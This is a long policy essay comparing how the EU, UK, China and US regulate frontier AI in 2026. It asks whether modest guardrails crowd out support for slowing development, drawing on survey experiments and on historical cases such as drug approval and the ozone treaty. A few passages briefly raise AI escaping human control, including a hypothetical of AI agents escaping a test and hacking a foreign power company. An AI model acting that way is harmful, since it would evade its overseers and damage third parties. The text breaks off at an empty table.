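British governments have been more open about the risk of catastrophe from AI than their laws suggest. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK persuaded the US, China and the EU to sign a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That promise is a gate on development and deployment, but no British law enforces it.

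The UK's economic policy, however, favours expanding AI. The government's January 2025 plan for AI aimed to increase public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The UK also cooperates with other countries to protect technology without slowing its development. In November 2026 it joined the US and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

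### China's gate for chatbots

China sets stricter conditions for release than the other three governments, but mainly to control content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules and block a foreign one.

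A technical standard from February 2024 describes what the assessment measures. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and put a random sample of at least 1,000 to its service, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. A good score is evidence that a chatbot is politically safe, but it is little evidence of how well the underlying model can hack.

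China's 2023 rules don't apply to research that a company keeps from the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a far more capable model and use it internally without having to comply with them. The European law has a similar gap, so neither China's content rules, which are the strictest, nor the EU's risk rules, which are the broadest, directly address AI models that help to build their successors.

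Chinese officials discuss loss of control. A nonbinding, government-backed safety framework from 2024, revised in 2025, warns that AI could escape human control and help people acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", in the wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The phrase is compatible with any pace of development, provided people stay in charge.

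China has also set targets for faster adoption. A 2025 plan calls for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In a speech in July 2026, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. A government that wants wide adoption could still agree to slow frontier development, but open models would make an agreement harder to enforce because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. China's October proposal to control exports of weights is in tension with Xi's support for open-source AI.

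### What the US-China dialogue covers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between the US and China in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the talks.

During Xi's visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue, which would cover "risks and benefits", and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The next round was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese announcement. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both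 leaders would use the term "super intelligence", though the Xinhua announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

The channel is meant to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing sees an attack from American servers and has to decide whether Washington ordered it. A quick and credible warning could stop Beijing from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saw this problem in OpenAI's hacking incidents and called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

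Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, wanted to know what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. The state laws mostly apply only after someone is hurt, but a hotline needs a different test. A harmless break-in at a nuclear plant could be more urgent than a fatal factory accident, because a government is more likely to mistake the break-in for an attack.

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. His government was therefore preparing to discuss with China a kind of testing that it left voluntary at home. His list included no limits on how fast either country could develop AI.

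When Trump met other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements", a milder position than calling the danger a hoax, but that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

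The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Bessent, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 on decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements restrict what armies do with AI but leave developers free to improve it.

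The next formal round was set for 27 November, again within the trade negotiations, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. That arrangement involves senior officials, but it also makes the talks vulnerable to disputes over chips and tariffs. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thought Beijing no longer knew whom in the divided American government it could talk to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

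China is the one country where the US does try to slow AI development. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, a new rule began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five other countries, to stop Chinese companies from using them in foreign data centres. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. American officials thus accept that a government can deliberately hold back AI progress, but they refuse to do it to their own companies.

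### The four governments compared

| | EU | UK | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding guardrails | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | None specific to frontier models | Security assessment and registration of public AI services; content rules | None in a federal AI statute; state laws on plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits |
| Power to stop a model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it within the EU | None on grounds of catastrophic risk | Can refuse to register a service, suspend it or block it | No standing power under AI law; used export controls in June 2026 |
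| Position on slowing development | Von der Leyen supports efforts by the industry; Virkkunen calls a global deal unrealistic | Plans a large expansion of computing capacity | Promotes rapid adoption and open-source AI | Refuses |
| Language on catastrophe | Law covers systemic risk; Code names loss of control | Signed a 2023 warning of "catastrophic" harm | Signed the same warning; stresses human control | Signed it under Biden; Trump calls the warnings a hoax |

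By early December 2026, none of these governments had accepted pacing as a policy. Von der Leyen came closest, but she endorsed a slowdown that companies would carry out, and within weeks she was urging Europe to build frontier models faster.

Gold described the White House as "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. The EU and China both have binding rules, which supports her on that point, but Washington is far from alone in wanting AI to advance quickly. The European law also weakens the common American objection that mandatory guardrails are the first step towards a slowdown. The EU gave itself the power to recall a model without limiting how fast developers could build the next one, though it had held that power for only four months.

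## Does a modest rule weaken support for a stronger one?

People who want to limit the speed of AI development disagree about whether guardrails like the EU's make such a limit more likely. Some fear that voters and legislators will consider the problem solved once companies publish safety plans and hire auditors. Others expect each rule to supply the staff and evidence that a stricter one needs. Experiments on environmental policy give the first group some support. No comparable experiment on AI regulation seems to exist yet.

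### Crowding out and building up

Crowding out occurs when adopting a weaker measure lowers support for a stronger one. A voter who hears that the leading American developers have agreed to outside audits may worry less about AI, and so care less about a law that would slow it down. The weaker measure can also appeal to people because it lets them believe that nobody has to make a sacrifice. Opponents of a stricter law can then argue that the existing rule should be given time to work, and a legislator who voted for that rule can tell constituents that the problem is under control.

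Companies have a reason to encourage this. In a formal model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), companies facing an active regulator restrain themselves to head off public regulation, which benefits the companies and harms activists. In the model, self-regulation also saves administrative costs but causes delays. Crowding out is therefore not always bad for the public. Dana and Nadler point out in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that it may save money if the companies' effort is genuine.

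When a modest rule leads to a stronger one, it does so through institutions more than public opinion. A government can't enforce a limit on capabilities unless it can measure them, and a testing programme trains people who can. Incident reports show which safeguards fail. Auditors who earn their living from a mandatory check have a reason to lobby for more checks, and companies that already comply may want the law to bind their rivals. A legislature that later decides to limit the pace of AI would already have much of the institutional capacity it needs, even if the first rule hadn't changed voters' minds.

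Both effects can occur together, with public interest fading while officials become more capable. A person can lose interest in a carbon tax within minutes of hearing about an easier option, but an agency needs years to build expertise. Survey experiments are therefore much better at detecting crowding out than gains in expertise.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. The economist Richard Thaler remarked that the only source anyone had cited for the idea that nudges replace stronger policies was a newspaper opinion piece. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein had co-written that piece. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they recall the remark and describe how they set out to gather evidence.

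Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether offering people a nudge reduces their support for a stronger policy. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiments, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have to give up the tax to get the nudge. Later experiments varied which policy participants decided on first.

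| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support when the nudge was also on offer, or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's cost to consumers stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| New test, with the cost stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge towards pension saving | 400 | 44% | 44% |
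| Order of decisions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows are each small enough to be due to chance. But across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move someone with average support for the tax down about 12 places in a ranking of 100 people by support.

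The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. Deciding on the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt that nudge afterwards.

In the last experiment, with 757 people, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among those who considered it first and 60 per cent among those who considered the nudge first, but 72 per cent among those told, before deciding on the tax, that the nudge would do little to cut emissions. Carnegie Mellon University, where Hagmann and Loewenstein worked, said this information did not make people less willing to support the nudge. Telling participants that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well.

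Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Politicians could apply this to AI by saying plainly that an audit does not limit how fast a company builds its next model. Amodei came close to this when he signed the White House accord and treated the question as still open, while Trump's praise for "self-policing" gave listeners more reason to think it was closed.

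### Saving energy at home

Seth Werfel found a similar effect without offering anyone a new policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, many Japanese households cut their use of electricity. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel reports survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to list what they had done to save energy. This group was less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among people who had done more. Werfel argues that remembering their own efforts made people feel that enough progress was being made.

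Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports the same effect in a later experiment in New Zealand. The researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and told some of them how much individual action matters for the climate. Those who were told this were less supportive of national climate policy. As with the pension nudge, the effect was weaker on a different subject, in this case biodiversity protection.

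Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Moderating spillover* (2021). They report that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support dropped only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs would fall on individuals rather than industry.

That condition may explain much of the disagreement. Hagmann's and Werfel's participants were considering a carbon tax, and the New Zealand survey asked about higher fuel prices. Both would raise people's own bills, which gives them a motive to believe that something cheaper will do. A limit on the pace of AI would first affect a few very rich companies, so voters might have less motive to believe that a weaker rule is enough. Opponents could give them one by arguing that a slowdown would hurt everyone, by delaying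 medical treatments or losing a lead over China.

### When an industry regulates itself

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) examines voluntary environmental programmes, the closest parallel to the AI companies' promises. Its experiments involved voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. Even modest programmes made all three less interested in strict regulation.

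In one example from Malhotra (2019), participants first rated their support for strict rules such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read that companies would voluntarily use recycled plastic, and rated the ban again. The researchers varied whether companies promised 30 or 70 per cent recycled content and whether half or all of the companies took part.

Whether companies took part mattered more than what they promised. In simulations, the side favouring regulation won in 68 per cent of cases when the industry did nothing, 16 per cent when every company made the weak promise and 4 per cent when every company made the strong one. An industry could thus get most of the political benefit from the weak promise, as long as every company made it.

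These results weaken the idea that crowding out happens only when people pay for the policy themselves, since companies are the first to pay for a packaging ban. But the design may exaggerate the effect, because someone who rates a ban, reads about a voluntary programme and then rates the ban again may guess that the researchers expect a different answer.

The September accord resembles the broad but weak promise, since the leading American developers signed it and it carries no penalties. On this evidence, it would reduce demand for binding rules more than a stricter promise by Anthropic alone would. But the accord leaves out Chinese developers, so a voter who worries about AI everywhere may see it as covering only part of the industry.

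### How far the findings apply to AI

Crowding out also affects people who know about policy. More than half of the policy school's graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the officials in Malhotra's study reacted much as voters did. Experts may therefore be no more immune than anyone else. But all of these people were answering surveys, without the pressure from lobbyists, party leaders and elections that legislators face.

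Stated support can also change without changing a law. In Hagmann's first experiment, a majority still supported the tax after support fell by 15 percentage points. But in a legislature where 52 of 100 members favour a bill, losing three of them would defeat it. The effect of crowding out on law therefore depends heavily on how close the vote would have been.

Safety tests also differ from green nudges because they can produce alarming results. A household on a renewable energy plan learns nothing new about the climate, but an AI developer that tests its models may find that they can help someone make a biological weapon. A duty to publish that finding could increase demand for stricter rules. A modest rule might build support this way within weeks, whereas expertise grows slowly.

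People may also see guardrails and pacing as answers to different problems. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, and a rule on children's chatbots would probably not change support for a slowdown. An audit of whether developers can control their models is much closer to the reason for slowing down, so it is more likely to reduce support for a slowdown.

### What surveys about AI can tell us

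Existing surveys measure what people want from AI regulation, but not whether getting one rule makes them want another less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

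But even the less popular options, including self-regulation, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. So people who would rather have a government rule may accept a company promise if offered one. The survey can't show whether they would then stop asking for more, because respondents weren't told that any of the proposals was already in force.

Americans do not seem to think the problem has been solved. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 78 per cent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI. These answers are hard to reconcile with the sense of sufficient progress that Werfel described.

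*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey study, gives a reason to expect a modest rule to build support for a stronger one. It found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support both softer and stronger AI regulation. If a testing programme earned the public's trust, it might make a stricter law easier to pass. But this is only a correlation, and people who trust the government may differ from others in many ways.

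One experiment comes close to the question, although it concerns the welfare of AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had participants imagine working at a technology company that had built a model with subjective experience, meaning it could feel something. Some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. All then said whether they would support continuing the project.

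Among members of the public, 42 per cent supported continuing when they knew nothing about safeguards, 48 per cent when safeguards existed and 21 per cent when there were none. Each group had only about 250 people, so the 6-point rise could be due to chance, but the 21-point drop is far too large for that. Learning that safeguards existed changed few minds, perhaps because many people had already assumed that a company would take precautions. If opinions about catastrophic risk follow the same pattern, a voluntary promise would only slightly weaken support for limiting the pace of AI development, and a transparency law that exposed missing safeguards could strengthen it considerably.

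### An experiment that would test crowding out directly

A survey could put the question about AI itself. All participants would read the same short account of the dangers and the same pacing proposal, such as a law that bars a new model from helping to build its successor for 90 days. They would differ only in what they read in between:

| Group | Additional information | What the comparison with group 1 would show |
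|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | The leading developers have promised outside audits, without penalties | Whether a voluntary promise lowers support for pacing |
| 3 | A law requires safety plans and incident reports, with fines | Whether a transparency law does so |
| 4 | A new law protects children who use chatbots | Whether any new AI rule has this effect |
| 5 | As in group 2, plus a statement that audits do not limit the speed of development | Whether honesty about the limits removes the effect |
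| 6 | As in group 3, plus an incident that came to light because of the law | Whether evidence from a weak rule raises support |

Participants would then rate their support for the proposal and say whether they thought the danger was already being dealt with. If support fell in group 2 but not in group 4, and more people in group 2 thought the danger was being dealt with, that would be strong evidence of crowding out. Researchers could adapt question wording from the supporting information published by Malhotra and colleagues.

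If about half the public supports the proposal, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires roughly 1,600 people per group, or 9,600 in total. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasts. The researchers should also question legislators and their staff, but they probably couldn't recruit more than 200 per group, which would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

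Some participants would already know about the real accord or the state laws. Any effect of that knowledge would also be present in group 1, so the experiment could underestimate crowding out. It also wouldn't measure the effect of anything officials learn from running a testing programme for years.

### When crowding out makes a guardrail a bad bargain

A guardrail can be worth adopting even if it weakens support for pacing, because it reduces risk directly. Suppose a guardrail removes 10 per cent of the catastrophic risk and a pacing law removes half of whatever risk remains. If the pacing law has a 20 per cent chance of passing without the guardrail, forgoing the guardrail to wait for the law reduces expected risk by 10 per cent. Adopting the guardrail achieves the same reduction even if it leaves the pacing law no chance of passing, and a larger one if the law could still pass.

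The result changes if pacing is likely to pass. If it has a 60 per cent chance, waiting reduces the expected risk by 30 per cent. Adopting the guardrail then does more harm than good if it lowers that chance below about 44 per cent. That 16-point drop is about as large as several in Hagmann's experiments, although those were drops in public support, not in the probability that a law will pass.

People who want a slowdown therefore have most reason to worry about weak rules when a strong one is within reach. No strong rule was within reach in the US in 2026, because the administration had ruled out limiting the pace of AI development and the main bill in Congress contained no general limit on speed. Rejecting guardrails to keep up pressure for a slowdown would have meant giving up a sure benefit for a small chance of a larger one.

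## What happened after limited first rules in other fields?

Survey experiments track opinions for a few minutes, so they can't show how a sequence of laws develops, which can take decades. Limited first rules in four other fields are old enough to show what followed. The US tightened its rules on new drugs after 24 years, and governments tightened the ozone treaty after three. A partial ban on nuclear tests stayed partial for a generation, and a looser rule replaced a pause on risky virus research.

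These cases can show how a first rule leads to a stricter one, or fails to, but not how often. They are well-known cases chosen for their different outcomes, and people rarely write histories of rules that were never revisited. So the fact that two of the four cases led to stricter rules doesn't mean that the chance is one half.

### New drugs: the regulator's silence stops meaning yes

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. A law signed on 25 June 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but according to the FDA's history, approval was automatic if the agency did not act in time. The agency normally had 60 days and could take at most 180.

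FDA officials began asking for more than the law required. In 1955 they refused a cancer drug because its maker had not shown that it worked. They reasoned that an ineffective drug for a serious disease is unsafe if patients could take a better one.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on new drugs of doubtful value sold at high prices. The economist Sam Peltzman doubts that the hearings would have led to a law without thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of European babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the US market, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use. Although the existing rule had largely worked, the disaster abroad led Congress to replace it.

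The amendments of October 1962 required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline. Under the amendments, government contractors also retested drugs already on sale that had been approved since 1938 for effectiveness, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024).

Before the deadline was removed in 1962, a drug that nobody had time to review could go on sale, but afterwards it had to wait. The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to admittedly crude figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 paper by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas.

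Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the amendments reduced drug development and harmed consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, he built a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, fitted it to the years before the amendments, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new compounds a year, so he attributed the whole difference of 25 to the law. He put the net harm to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases, leaving aside any effect on safety.

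He also found little sign that the law had selectively removed bad drugs. He thought his data would have looked much the same if Congress had set an arbitrary quota on new drugs. If he was right, the gate had become a speed limit in the sense discussed earlier. But in one of his own comparisons, the share of drugs with doubtful evaluations fell by about half. The American Medical Association's evaluations raised doubts about 16 of 80 drugs introduced just before the law and 9 of 94 introduced after it. He considered the statistical evidence for that drop too weak to rely on.

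The main criticism is that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model couldn't explain. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and better science had made safety tests more expensive. All of this would have reduced the number of new drugs even if Congress had done nothing. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier drop, but a reader who distrusts the model has reason to doubt that the number would have recovered without them.

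Grabowski and colleagues compared the US with Britain, which had the same science and the same scandal but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. Even assuming that regulation caused none of the British decline, they estimated that the US amendments had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which explained more than a third of the total rise in cost. They chose their assumptions to produce a low estimate, so the true share is probably between a third and Peltzman's 100 per cent.

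The drug case is the clearest example for AI of a modest check turning into a strict one. The agency, the application process and the reviewers already existed in 1962, so Congress needed only to raise the standard and remove the deadline. The voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order is much weaker than the 1938 law, but people who fear that the review could become strict have a precedent.

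### Ozone: a partial cut becomes a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on production. That same year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

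The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, set the first binding limits, which governments tightened twice in about five years. It originally required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the developed countries' deadline up to 1 January 1996, according to the International Energy Agency's *Montreal Protocol*.

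Substitutes made the stricter targets affordable. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, so a ban would harm it much less than it would harm a company with nothing else to sell. The treaty also made research on substitutes worthwhile by guaranteeing that customers would need them. In 1992 governments added one group of substitutes to the controlled list because it also damaged ozone, and in 2016 they agreed to phase down another, the HFCs, because it warms the climate.

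The treaty also set up regular scientific reviews. Expert panels published their first assessments in 1989, in time for the London meeting, and have continued to report on the science, the technology and the costs. Governments can tighten limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds every member, so one reluctant parliament can't delay the change. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the adjustments agreed in London took effect in 1991, while the amendment agreed at the same meeting took effect in 1992.

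The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, to keep factories from moving there. A country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. Developing countries that joined got extra time and, from 1991, money from a special fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and the US Environmental Protection Agency expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of the century.

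The ozone treaties are the best example of a ratchet, a sequence in which each rule makes a stricter one easier to adopt and harder to reverse. But the 1987 Montreal Protocol already limited quantities, so most of the sequence shows a weak limit growing into a strong one. The step from Vienna to Montreal is closer to what advocates of pacing hope for, because it went from an agreement about research to a limit in two and a half years. It's hard to say how much the Vienna agreement contributed, since scientists discovered the ozone hole at about the same time.

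### Nuclear tests: the visible harm disappears

The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 test explosions in 1962. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout across the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) mentions a later government study that tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the US. Protesters, doctors and several governments wanted a complete ban.

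In August 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, covering those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The treaty also committed its signatories to work towards complete disarmament, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but it set no date.

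Nuclear testing continued underground for three decades after the partial ban of 1963. The United Nations adopted a comprehensive ban on 10 September 1996, but it is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the US, China and Russia (Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023), according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

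The partial ban may have helped cause the delay. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, write that it "unexpectedly tempered public pressure and governmental action" towards a complete ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race. The historian Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, agrees that popular pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major concern. This is the crowding out that the survey experiments found, but across a whole movement. Both sources are short essays, and neither measures opinion before and after the treaty. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), written for a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, points out that some campaigners kept up the pressure.

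The negotiations give a reason to doubt that a complete ban was available in 1963. It was hard to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten, and Kennedy was prepared to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, but withdrew the offer in July 1963, saying that inspectors would be spies.

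Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the votes in the Senate for a treaty. The partial ban passed 80 to 19 after the heads of the armed forces endorsed it. It would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted against it. The military would have opposed a complete ban, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered testing essential to American superiority.

The partial ban therefore probably didn't prevent a complete one in 1963. It more plausibly prolonged the wait afterwards, partly because protest faded. Kennedy had also won over the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, which strengthened the organisations with the most to lose from a complete ban.

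The partial ban was still worth having. It greatly reduced fallout, and Wittner credits it with showing that arms control was possible, which helped later treaties. The comprehensive ban has also had an effect, though it is not in force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. That restraint is fragile, because both the US and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

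An AI rule could have the same weakness if it stopped the failures that the public sees while companies kept building stronger models for internal use. Laws against releasing dangerous models would do little about models that companies use only for their own research, much as the 1963 treaty did little about underground nuclear tests in Nevada.

### Risky virus research: the pause came first

In 2011, two research teams announced they had modified a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such experiments help scientists recognise dangerous strains early, while critics feared a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic.

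On 17 October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause was meant to last only until the government had a permanent policy.

The pause stopped more research than intended. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Before an agency funded an experiment expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic virus, a panel would weigh the experiment's risks and benefits. Agencies sent the panel only a handful of projects in the following years, which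 critics took as a sign that the rule covered too little research.

After the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials and scientists suspected a laboratory accident, and the US government tightened its rules again. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader review policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed a stricter order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order covered many more pathogens than the three in the 2014 pause. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but missed the deadline.

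This case, which followed the reverse order, is a warning against starting with a slowdown and working out the details later. A broad pause quickly affects useful work, and every exemption makes the rest of the pause harder to defend. Officials could also end this pause by finishing a review, without showing that the research had become safer. The case doesn't prove that pauses always give way to weaker rules, though, since a new pause followed eight years later.

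Trump's order also bears on his government's argument about AI, because it shows that his administration does not reject precaution in general. He suspended a line of research because of a catastrophe it might cause, even though scientists still disagree about whether such research has ever started a pandemic. This pause was much easier to impose than one on AI would be, because the government was paying for the research and could stop paying. It could not stop privately funded laboratories this way, and it doesn't pay for most frontier AI development either.

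### What climate researchers learned about the order of policies

Climate researchers have studied this question more systematically, calling it policy sequencing. Economists usually recommend pricing carbon emissions as the cheapest way to reduce them, but voters dislike it. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), observed that California and the European Union began with support for clean energy and added a carbon price later. The early policies made clean technology cheaper and created companies that profited from it and then lobbied for stricter rules.

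Suppose coal power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide, while solar power costs 30 cents. A carbon price would have to reach $250 a tonne before solar could compete. If subsidies help bring the cost of solar down to 8 cents, a price of $30 is enough. Many legislators might accept a $30 price, though few would vote for one of $250.

Meckling and colleagues also warned that companies can collect more subsidy than they need and then defend it, and that a country can become locked into a technology it supported too early.

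Michael Pahle and colleagues, in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), used Germany and California to work out how an early policy can make a stricter one easier to adopt later. They grouped the obstacles into the policy's cost, its effect on powerful groups, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without contributing. An early policy helps if it reduces at least one of these obstacles. By this standard, even a modest and popular rule doesn't help if it produces reports nobody uses.

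Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff tested the idea on a larger group of countries in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022). Countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after almost every other type of climate policy. In any given year, the countries that introduced one already had more climate policies than those that did not. More recent adopters moved faster and had fewer earlier policies.

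These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because a country whose voters care about the climate will probably adopt many policies, including a carbon price, even if none of them makes the next one easier. The first result also doesn't show how often early policies lead to a carbon price. Suppose 100 countries subsidise clean energy and 30 of them later adopt a carbon price. All 30 adopters had subsidies first, but only 30 per cent of the countries with subsidies went on to a price. People who expect AI guardrails to lead to pacing need a figure like that 30 per cent, which a history of successful sequences can't provide.

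### What separates a ratchet from a stall

| | Drugs, 1938 | CFCs, 1987 | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Virus research, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
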